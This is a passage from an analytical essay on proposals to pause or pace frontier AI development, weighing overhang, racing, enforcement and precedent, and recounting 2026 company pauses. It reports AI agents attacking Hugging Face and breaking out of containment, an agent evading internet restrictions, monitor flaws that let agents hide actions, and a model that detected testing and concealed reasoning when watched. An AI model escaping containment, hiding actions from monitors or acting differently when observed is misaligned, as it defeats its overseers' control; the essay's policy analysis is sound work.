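Regulators could avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually, but this could take years. If they let effective training power grow at twice its usual yearly factor, 8.4-fold instead of 4.2-fold, the backlog would halve each year. A 74-fold backlog would then take about six years to clear, and a 2.7-fold one about a year and a half. Belrose doubts that governments would keep to such a schedule, because pressure to lift the limit at once would grow as countries outside the pause caught up. The policy researcher David Manheim, her main opponent in the debate, agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would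 make a sudden jump more likely. But he said nobody was proposing this, and that advocates saw a pause as a step towards lasting international rules.

The objection also assumes that progress without a pause is gradual. Belrose had good reasons to expect this in 2023, including the steeply diminishing returns to computing power. It is less certain in 2026, since Fist and Khan cannot rule out weekly jumps if AI takes over AI research. Slowing that automated research might make progress smoother. So overhang is a serious problem for a long pause on large training runs alone, especially if governments end it all at once. It is a small problem if the pause also covers algorithmic research, but such a pause is much harder to enforce.

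### The careful stop and the careless continue

Grace's list of reasons people give against slowing down begins with Alexander's argument that if campaigners mainly slow American developers, the competence and values of people elsewhere will decide the future. Alexander also argues that criticism within America will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones will develop advanced AI first. In Shah's example, the public demands limits on computing power for "AGI companies". The limits apply to the firms that have safety teams, while a company that dismisses the idea of AGI says it is only building powerful tools and carries on. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to take jobs, perhaps remotely, with laboratories in countries that haven't paused, and expects those countries' governments to invest more to pull ahead.

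Manheim replied that he and other advocates already accepted much of this. They did not want one country or company to halt on its own, partly because that would help the least responsible developers.

Grace challenges the assumption that a careful developer should race if its rival is racing. She built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and some of its safety work also helps the other side. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and an unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The rival is also more likely to waste a good outcome. If the careful side puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 per cent to zero. In the model, it should still choose safety because half the benefit of that work reaches the rival.

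A simplified version shows why. Suppose a rival that builds safe AGI has a 5 per cent chance of squandering the future, and the careful side has none. If both race, humanity has a 93 per cent chance of avoiding doom, and the winner preserves on average 97.5 per cent of the future's value, so the expected value is about 91 per cent. If the careful side works only on safety, the rival is certain to win, but the risk of doom falls to 3.5 per cent, so the expected value is 96.5 per cent × 95 per cent, or about 92 per cent. This slight advantage disappears if less than about 35 per cent of the benefit of the safety work reaches the rival. Grace says that her models are probably not very good, and presents them as a reason to doubt intuitions about racing. They do show that a careful developer's lead may be worth less than the safety techniques it could share, but only if its rivals would use them.

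A developer with a lead can also use it to pause. Alexander reasons that if China is two years behind, the West can pause for slightly less than two years just before AI becomes dangerous and still finish first. Nobody knows the size of the lead that precisely, and people may not recognise when AI is about to become dangerous, so a real pause would have to be much shorter. This objection is strong against a long halt by careful developers alone. A rule that also binds their rivals largely removes it, provided the rule's definitions cover a company like the one in Shah's example.

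### Safety researchers need strong models

Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they test it, find faults and fix them. Belrose argues that a pause would interrupt this process by confining alignment researchers to old models. She treats the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and they produced theory that in her view achieved little and misled the field. She expects a pause to bring a similar period, in which mistaken ideas become orthodoxy because nobody can test them.

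The researcher Daniel Filan, commenting on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, thought she was too harsh on the early theory, some of which had anticipated the direction of modern alignment research. Another commenter pointed out that the failure of the old approach doesn't prove that the new one works. Training a model to be polite may teach it to play a pleasant character without giving it the goals its developers want. If so, researchers could have excellent models to experiment on and still make little progress on the main problem.

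Belrose wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned than it already was. OpenAI's models broke out in July 2026 despite the training methods she praised, which weakens the grounds for her optimism. But the break-out also supports her case for experiments on strong models, since researchers could hardly have observed that behaviour in GPT-4.

A pause on training wouldn't take away the models that already exist. Researchers in 2026 would still have systems far stronger than GPT-4, and Amodei thinks they have a great deal left to learn from them. A pause would therefore hinder safety research little at first, and more as researchers ran out of useful experiments. It would hinder them much more from the start if the rules stopped them from retraining the models or required official approval for each experiment. Belrose expects governments to require such approval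 because safety research can also advance capabilities, and she compares the likely delays to those in American drug regulation.

A related argument is that any delay should be saved until just before dangerous AI arrives. Grace finds this plausible but could see it going either way. The objection that a slowdown could raise the risk was a good reason not to pause immediately in 2023. It is a weaker reason now because the models have improved so much, unless the next generation behaves in ways that researchers cannot discover by studying today's models.

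### Work moves into hiding

Belrose expects illegal laboratories to appear inside the countries that pause. Their staff could rent computers abroad to avoid detection, and she presumes they would care less about safety than legal laboratories do. Legal companies would look for gaps in the definition of a frontier model. If frontier models are defined by their number of parameters, for instance, a company can build a model with fewer parameters and use them more efficiently.

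Gerald Monroe, a commenter who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that the most dangerous work would be hard to hide because models with human-level abilities need enormous racks of hardware. He said authorities could record where the large chip clusters are, or find them by their heat and power consumption. He wanted governments to monitor those clusters instead of imposing a pause, but the same monitoring would help them enforce one.

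A forbidden training run becomes easier to hide over time because it needs fewer chips. Suppose that a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips to train today. At the rates in the overhang example, a laboratory could train it on about 1,350 chips after three years and on fewer than 80 after five. If algorithmic research had stopped as well, the model would still need about 18,600 chips after five years. Alexander notes that training may eventually be possible on laptops. Astral Codex Ten also reports his experiment with an online forecasting tool, which predicted transformative AI in 2040. Even assuming drastic limits on everyone's computing power delayed the predicted date only to 2070.

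An illegal laboratory wouldn't necessarily match today's companies, since it would have fewer experts, less money and fewer chances to test its ideas. A law can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as long as hiding slows their work a lot. Secret research therefore looks manageable for the first few years of a pause if governments track large clusters, but after a decade of continued progress in algorithms, it could defeat the pause.

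### Enforcement concentrates power

If small groups can eventually train dangerous systems, governments will have to control those groups to keep a worldwide pause in place. Matthew Barnett thinks this would probably take a global police state. Governments can restrict chip production, but he points out that algorithmic progress often comes from small experiments and published ideas. To stop that progress, they would have to police what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

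In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose estimated a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if a global pause actually worked, and a 1 to 2 per cent existential risk from a technical failure of alignment. On these figures, a pause could lower the alignment risk by at most two percentage points while raising the risk of tyranny by thirty or more, so it would do more harm than good if permanent tyranny and extinction are equally bad. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent. On the same assumption, someone who agreed with him and thought an enforced pause carried a 5 per cent risk of tyranny should favour it if it cut the danger from AI by more than a quarter. After the debate, Manheim was convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions like these and very little was about values.

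He thought the threat of tyranny was a false alternative, because governments had controlled nuclear weapons through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arms-reduction treaties between Washington and Moscow without creating a world dictatorship. Monroe answered that the great powers had accepted limits only after building enormous arsenals, and offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name an effective ban on a very powerful and useful technology in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Industry had a replacement for CFCs, and cloning offered little military advantage. These precedents make tyranny look less likely than Belrose thought, but they also suggest that a full ban would be hard to achieve.

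Alexander calls it silly to worry that a pause would lead to world dictatorship. Global treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because they don't work, and he expects public support for a ban to collapse once it interferes with people's laptops. If he is right, dictatorship is less of a worry, but the pause would also end.

Power may also become concentrated without a pause, if a company keeps models far stronger than those the public has. Fist and Khan cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala, as an example of the harm very powerful companies have done. Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that AI concentrates power by default, and he opposed regulation that would reserve AI for a few supposedly safer corporations. Anyone raising the objection should therefore compare the power of a regulator with the power of an unregulated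 winner. The objection is weak against inspections of a few dozen large data centres, but strong against any plan to suppress AI for decades while the cost of building it keeps falling.

### A temporary stop becomes permanent

Barnett argues that a pause on AI could outlast its purpose, citing temporary halts that led to permanent ones. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty banning them above ground. Barnett put the chance that society will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10 to 50 per cent. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the one biologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms.

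Barnett's most important reason, which is specific to AI, is that a company required to prove its model is safe before resuming work may never succeed, since the model could be hiding its intentions. Governments might also keep extending the pause because they feared the jump in capabilities when it ended. People who want to protect their jobs or who dislike change would also have reasons to support an extension.

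Grace thinks delay is probably finite by default. She finds the fear that AI research would never restart so wild that she suspects she is missing part of the reasoning. Manheim was mostly persuaded that restrictions could hold AI back by a decade, but he doubted that a rule would survive once everyone agreed it had become pointless. Alexander also expects any pause to be temporary but is not completely reassured. He points out that California has in effect banned building houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a police state.

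Alexander considers a very long pause risky because he is pessimistic about a future without AI. He thinks that without it, humanity has at least a 50 per cent chance over the next century of dying out, mainly through synthetic biology, or falling into severe decline. He could still support a short, well-designed pause, which could make AI much safer while adding little to those other dangers.

Rules that hold AI back for ten or twenty years in law-abiding countries are a more plausible danger than a permanent worldwide ban. An expiry date would guard against this, but it would bring back the risk of a sudden jump if all the limits ended on the same day. A better rule would state in advance what evidence permits each next step and set a standard that a reasonably safe system could meet.

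### Does pacing avoid these problems?

Fist and Khan's version of pacing would restrict only research that crosses a threshold of severe risk, and would redirect that research's resources. According to the full report from the Institute for Progress, capabilities might still improve much faster under this plan than they do today. The government would avoid measures that put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or that set up an agency likely to be misused.

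The objections about overhang, lost models, surveillance and permanence are much weaker against pacing than against a halt. Under pacing, training continues, so developers use most improvements as they arrive. At the rates assumed earlier, a 90-day delay builds up only a 1.4-fold backlog. Safety researchers keep their access to new models and may gain computing power. The government can concentrate on a few large developers and need not police laptops. A limit on particular activities, even if prolonged, would restrict less than a prolonged ban on all frontier training.

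Overhang could return in another form. The institute wants America to build more data centres and power supplies, partly so that existing AI can spread. If the rules collapsed, companies could quickly switch those data centres from serving customers to research.

Pacing in one country also leaves its rivals free to catch up. The institute proposes extending America's lead, chiefly through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft. A reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that extending the lead presumably means accelerating the research that pacing is supposed to restrain. Export controls can slow a rival without speeding up American laboratories, so the two aims are compatible in principle. But a rival that sees America trying to widen the gap has less reason to slow its own research.

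Violations may be easier to hide under pacing than under a halt. The heat from a large data centre training a model would reveal a violation of a halt, but pacing allows the data centre to run, and an outsider can't tell from its power use whether it is serving customers or doing forbidden research. If Belrose is right that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, a company could also describe much of its capability research as safety work. Six of the institute's 23 recommendations are about technology for verifying what AI computers are doing, beginning with a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes.

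## What does one company achieve by slowing down alone?

The US government forced a few delays on American AI companies in 2026, but the companies chose most of that year's slowdowns themselves, and no law or agreement made their rivals slow down too. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by four weeks and delays its work by six. If the rival carries on as before, the rival finishes first, and the most capable system in the world arrives only four weeks later than it would have. If the company isn't in the lead, its delay doesn't hold back the frontier at all.

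This assumes that rivals don't react, but they may copy a careful company's example or feel less hurried once the leader slows down. The cases for slowing alone and for staying in front both depend on how much one company can change what the others do.

### The race to the top

Amodei says he helped found Anthropic because he thought a careful developer could lower the risk from the whole industry's models as well as its own. He calls this the "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. Anthropic also competes for staff, and when someone takes a job there because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers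 and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on them.

He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But it does give Anthropic a reason to stay at the front, since he thinks a company further back can still set an example for the others, but a weaker one. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He admits to many mistakes in handling this tension but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

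Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it was the first policy of its kind, and other leading companies followed with their own. Three years later Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI made the same promise, and a White House accord with the industry then encouraged similar steps. Anthropic's influence here is hard to measure, because OpenAI had its own reasons to invite scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

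Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up the field. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the gain came from AI itself. The estimate does not cover how much Anthropic's rivals sped up in response. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the safety researchers who recently broke with the company argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive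 self-improvement.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), used a numerical example to argue for staying in the race. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going right if Anthropic builds the decisive systems quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if another company does. If Anthropic has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, the overall chance of things going right is 70 per cent, which falls to 60 per cent if Anthropic drops out.

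On the same numbers, a moderate slowdown could still be worthwhile. If more time would raise Anthropic's chance of getting it right from 80 per cent to 90, its chance of finishing first could fall from a half to a third before the slowdown did any net harm. But if rivals would race less hard without Anthropic, and this raised their chance of getting it right to 70 per cent, Anthropic would achieve nothing by staying in the race. The argument also relies on a company's opinion of itself, and several companies may each believe that they are the one with the 80 per cent chance.

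### Promises to pause

A company can also promise in advance that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will not train or release the model further until certain safeguards are in place. This is a conditional commitment, often called an if-then commitment. For example, if tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would have to show that it could block such requests and keep thieves from stealing the model's weights before continuing.

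These promises were tentative from the start. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to a software company's first rough version of a product. He thought rigorous research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature, so companies should try something now, notice the problems and revise. He expected the commitments to be vague and poorly justified for a while. He suggested that critics might do better to ask how often a company revised its framework and whether it resolved the open questions it had listed.

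A company can weaken a safety promise by revising it. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 for the models of that time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. By then its policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history on Anthropic's website didn't mention the dropped promise, but a linked document marking the changes did.

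Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when a new version of the policy withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. If it has such a lead, the policy still provides for delay until the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up the lead.

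Anthropic gave the familiar reason that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay on the revision, accepts this but argues that once a company counts pressure from rivals as a reason to go on, it can negotiate with itself about when to stop. It concludes that the firm that benefits from continuing should not make the final decision alone.

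The new condition will seldom apply, because Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule, none of them would have to stop in a close race, which is when they have the least time for safety work. Under the old pledge, outsiders knew what kind of test result should make Anthropic stop. Now they also need to know how large Anthropic thinks its lead is. But the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could rewrite it alone, and did. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it believes that.

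### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

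On 7 August OpenAI also slowed development of Astra, its next flagship model, because the model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing work on one of its models over such concerns.

Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish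 that it is a false alarm, or they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune, *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). The large run restarted on 28 August under the new requirements. OpenAI said on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it launched Astra within days.

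Anthropic took similar steps that summer, after its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. It paused non-essential training and froze some of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The freeze on the riskier environments lasted several weeks. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, and it blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune (2026) reported.

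OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and the company immediately ended that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems in further tests. It also decided never to resume the affected run, even though the training process had correctly penalised the agent for what it did. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

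During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from isolated test areas, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. Some of the flaws they used were in open-source software that many other organisations run, including the data-compression tool Brotli. OpenAI repaired its systems, alerted the software's maintainers and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company seems to count from the day of the incident, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter.

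This is the best evidence that a company can gain something by stopping alone, even briefly. OpenAI found and fixed weaknesses before its models could use them, and users of Brotli benefited too. But the repairs were to the systems that contain the models, so they are little evidence of whether a later model will try to escape.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it had met its conditions, and the public learned of the resumption only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had reported several weaknesses after a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

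OpenAI also held back a finished model. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of Astra, after its researchers voiced safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt protected customers and anyone their agents might have harmed, but it did less to reduce the danger inside OpenAI.

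### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had set a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it could yet meet, and would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January.

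The company is building computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no return date, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan. These moves may matter more than the delay because they continue after pretraining starts.

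*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve later ones. The wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", so a company that improves its models through many small updates never has to wait if it decides that none of them advances the frontier.

The passage that StanislavKrym quotes from Amodei's essay concerns pretraining, though some news reports described the announcement as a pause in releasing models. Anthropic did not say that it had stopped other research. A commenter called Archimedes asked how anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between projects, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be planning to use its computing power for the later stages of their training. Another commenter replied that if the company were using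 the delay as cover to race ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Staff might, but that is a weak check because an outsider would need to know what Anthropic had planned to do in November.

### How much time did Anthropic gain?

The AI Futures Project's estimates of a few days or weeks come from a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. In the simulation, people, AI systems and experiments produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and more computing power yield stronger AI systems, which then do more of the research. The group compares how soon the simulated developers reach certain milestones with and without a given restriction.

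Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a sustained 14-day wait would gain about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the later full automation of nearly all white-collar work. They estimate that the pretraining delay would gain only two to three days for these milestones.

A 42-day delay gains so little because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can still use their current models as they improve algorithms, run experiments and prepare the postponed run. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If research with the new model would go *s* times as fast as with the old one, a delay of *T* days sets research back by *T* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

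| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Progress lost to a 42-day delay |
|---|---|
| 1.06 times as fast | 2.4 days |
| 1.25 times | 8.4 days |
| 1.5 times | 14 days |
| 2 times | 21 days |

This is much simpler than the group's model, but it shows that the answer depends on how much the new model speeds up research. We would expect a loss of two or three days if it made research 5 to 8 per cent faster. If models soon speed up research much more than that, the same six weeks will mean a much larger loss.

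The waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research two weeks late, so its successor arrives late and then has to wait as well. Suppose every new model doubles the speed of research. A 14-day wait then delays progress by seven days per model, or two weeks after two models and four weeks after four. A company that dropped the experiment after its first model would gain only seven days.

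These estimates are very uncertain because nobody knows how much future models will speed up research or how quickly new ideas will become harder to find. The group also thinks its model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimates don't measure what Anthropic gains in security, and a better-protected model could lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived just as soon.

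Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are so close together and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic fell six weeks behind, it would lose a large part of its lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right, the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, though the company may still lose six weeks of sales from the new model. A delay that gives up little of the lead is easier for a company to take alone, but it also does little to slow the frontier.

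### Did rivals slow down too?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice, for about 25 days in total, and held back its largest run for longer than the first pause. RogerDearnaley thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay. But the companies mostly stopped at different times. OpenAI had been training again for two months when Anthropic announced its delay. Each company gave its own incidents or safety standards as the reason for slowing down.

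Neither company stopped competing. Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, Lotz reports.

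A leading company that slows down may also slow some rivals without their consent. Developers can use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. RogerDearnaley believes that OpenAI and Anthropic have made this harder for Chinese companies, that those companies have started to fall behind as a result, and that OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have more room to delay. If he is right, some followers depend on the leader's newest models, and releasing those models later would hold the followers back too. If, as Amodei concedes, a leader speeds up the field by being ahead, easing off should slow it at least a little. Easing off wouldn't hold back a rival with its own ideas and enough computing power to test them.

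Anthropic's caution did not hurt its share price, which rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the delay because they expected it to cost so little. They might react differently to a company that gave up its position at the frontier. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement could be difficult.

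## How could a whole industry be slowed?

When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026, neither could count on its rivals to do the same. Biologists have twice stopped a line of research together, and people who want AI developers to do this often cite those cases.

### When biologists stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned him of the danger, and he postponed the work. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy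 itself inside bacteria. No law required laboratories to comply, but they appear to have done so.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger precautions for more dangerous experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weakened to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned this agreement into guidelines, which it relaxed over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

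The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. By late 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it, and it lasted a year. In January 2013 they declared it over for countries that had decided on their safety rules, while US-funded laboratories waited for the US government to finish its own. Both teams had published their results in full during the pause.

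In both cases the scientists could say exactly which experiments should stop, and few laboratories could do them. Public funders paid for much of the work and could make a voluntary pause a condition of their grants. In 1974, biologists who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, but hardly any had a product to sell. The flu researchers gave up even less, since the two leading teams had already done their most controversial experiments.

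There are also few frontier AI companies, and their data centres are harder to hide than a laboratory bench. But these companies have billions of dollars of sales at stake, keep much of their research secret, and get their money from investors and customers who would mostly prefer them to continue. They have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria either. OpenAI's agents broke out of the environments that were supposed to contain them.

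### Why rivals may not simply agree

Unlike the biologists, the companies also have to contend with antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule an agreement between competitors to limit output illegal without considering whether the limit was sensible. Customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

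In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a defence much like the argument for slowing AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court told the society to take that argument to Congress. Competitors may still set technical standards together, so an agreement to run the same safety tests would be much easier to defend than an agreement to postpone products.

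In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a law. They name antitrust law as an obstacle. It mainly threatens the versions that rely on an agreement or a shared auditor, because under public pressure each company decides for itself, and a law would require them all to pause.

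American law gives companies some ways to coordinate without breaking antitrust law. They may lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies, as the Supreme Court held in a 1940 oil price-fixing case.

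A company is also allowed to slow down because a rival is doing so, provided they have not agreed on it. But no company wants to go first. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If other companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their requirements.

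### Three ways to set the pace

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the possible rules into safety gates, speed limits and input limits. The leading proposal for a safety gate is to make permission depend on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The leading proposal for a speed limit is a waiting period, and for an input limit it is a cap on research compute.

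| | Safety case | Waiting period | Research compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must measure | The risk from training or using a model | The time since training ended, and what the model is used for | Computing power spent on making AI more capable |
| Who decides | Outside assessors or an agency, case by case | Legislators set the period, and an agency may lengthen it | Legislators or companies set the cap, and auditors check the records |
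| A likely evasion | Persuading assessors with weak evidence | Splitting a large advance into small updates | Describing capability research as safety research |
| Estimated delay | No fixed amount | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About a year, for a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 |

The two estimates come from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has tested either rule on a real industry, and the group favours both.

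### Permission that depends on a safety case

A rule could require a developer to explain, before it trains or uses a model, what could go wrong and why its safeguards are sufficient. The developer could go ahead only if assessors accepted the argument. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes a version that uses numerical risk estimates. Several outside organisations would have an employee's level of access to each company and would estimate the risk from its operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit.

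In the group's example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation might lower that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping America ahead of China. For three frontier companies, the group calculates that this means an average risk of roughly 1 per cent per company per month. Three companies each running a 1 per cent monthly risk for 18 months would create a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42 per cent. If the slowdown made the same progress take 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be 60 per cent. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as the slowdown gets longer, or the regulator needs a second limit on the total.

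The group admits that even 1 per cent is enormous compared with the American aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and says that AI companies might still find the limit extremely hard to meet. This is partly because strong enough evidence is hard to get. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what it would take to bring existential risk down to 0.25 per cent. It argues that a developer may have good reason to think a model is probably safe and still be unable to show that it almost certainly is. To reach 0.25 per cent from an initial estimate of 20 per cent, a developer needs evidence about 100 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. A clean test result is much weaker evidence than that if a dangerous model would often pass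 too.

According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule requiring a convincing safety case would have blocked the release, if the assessors had been able and willing to refuse.

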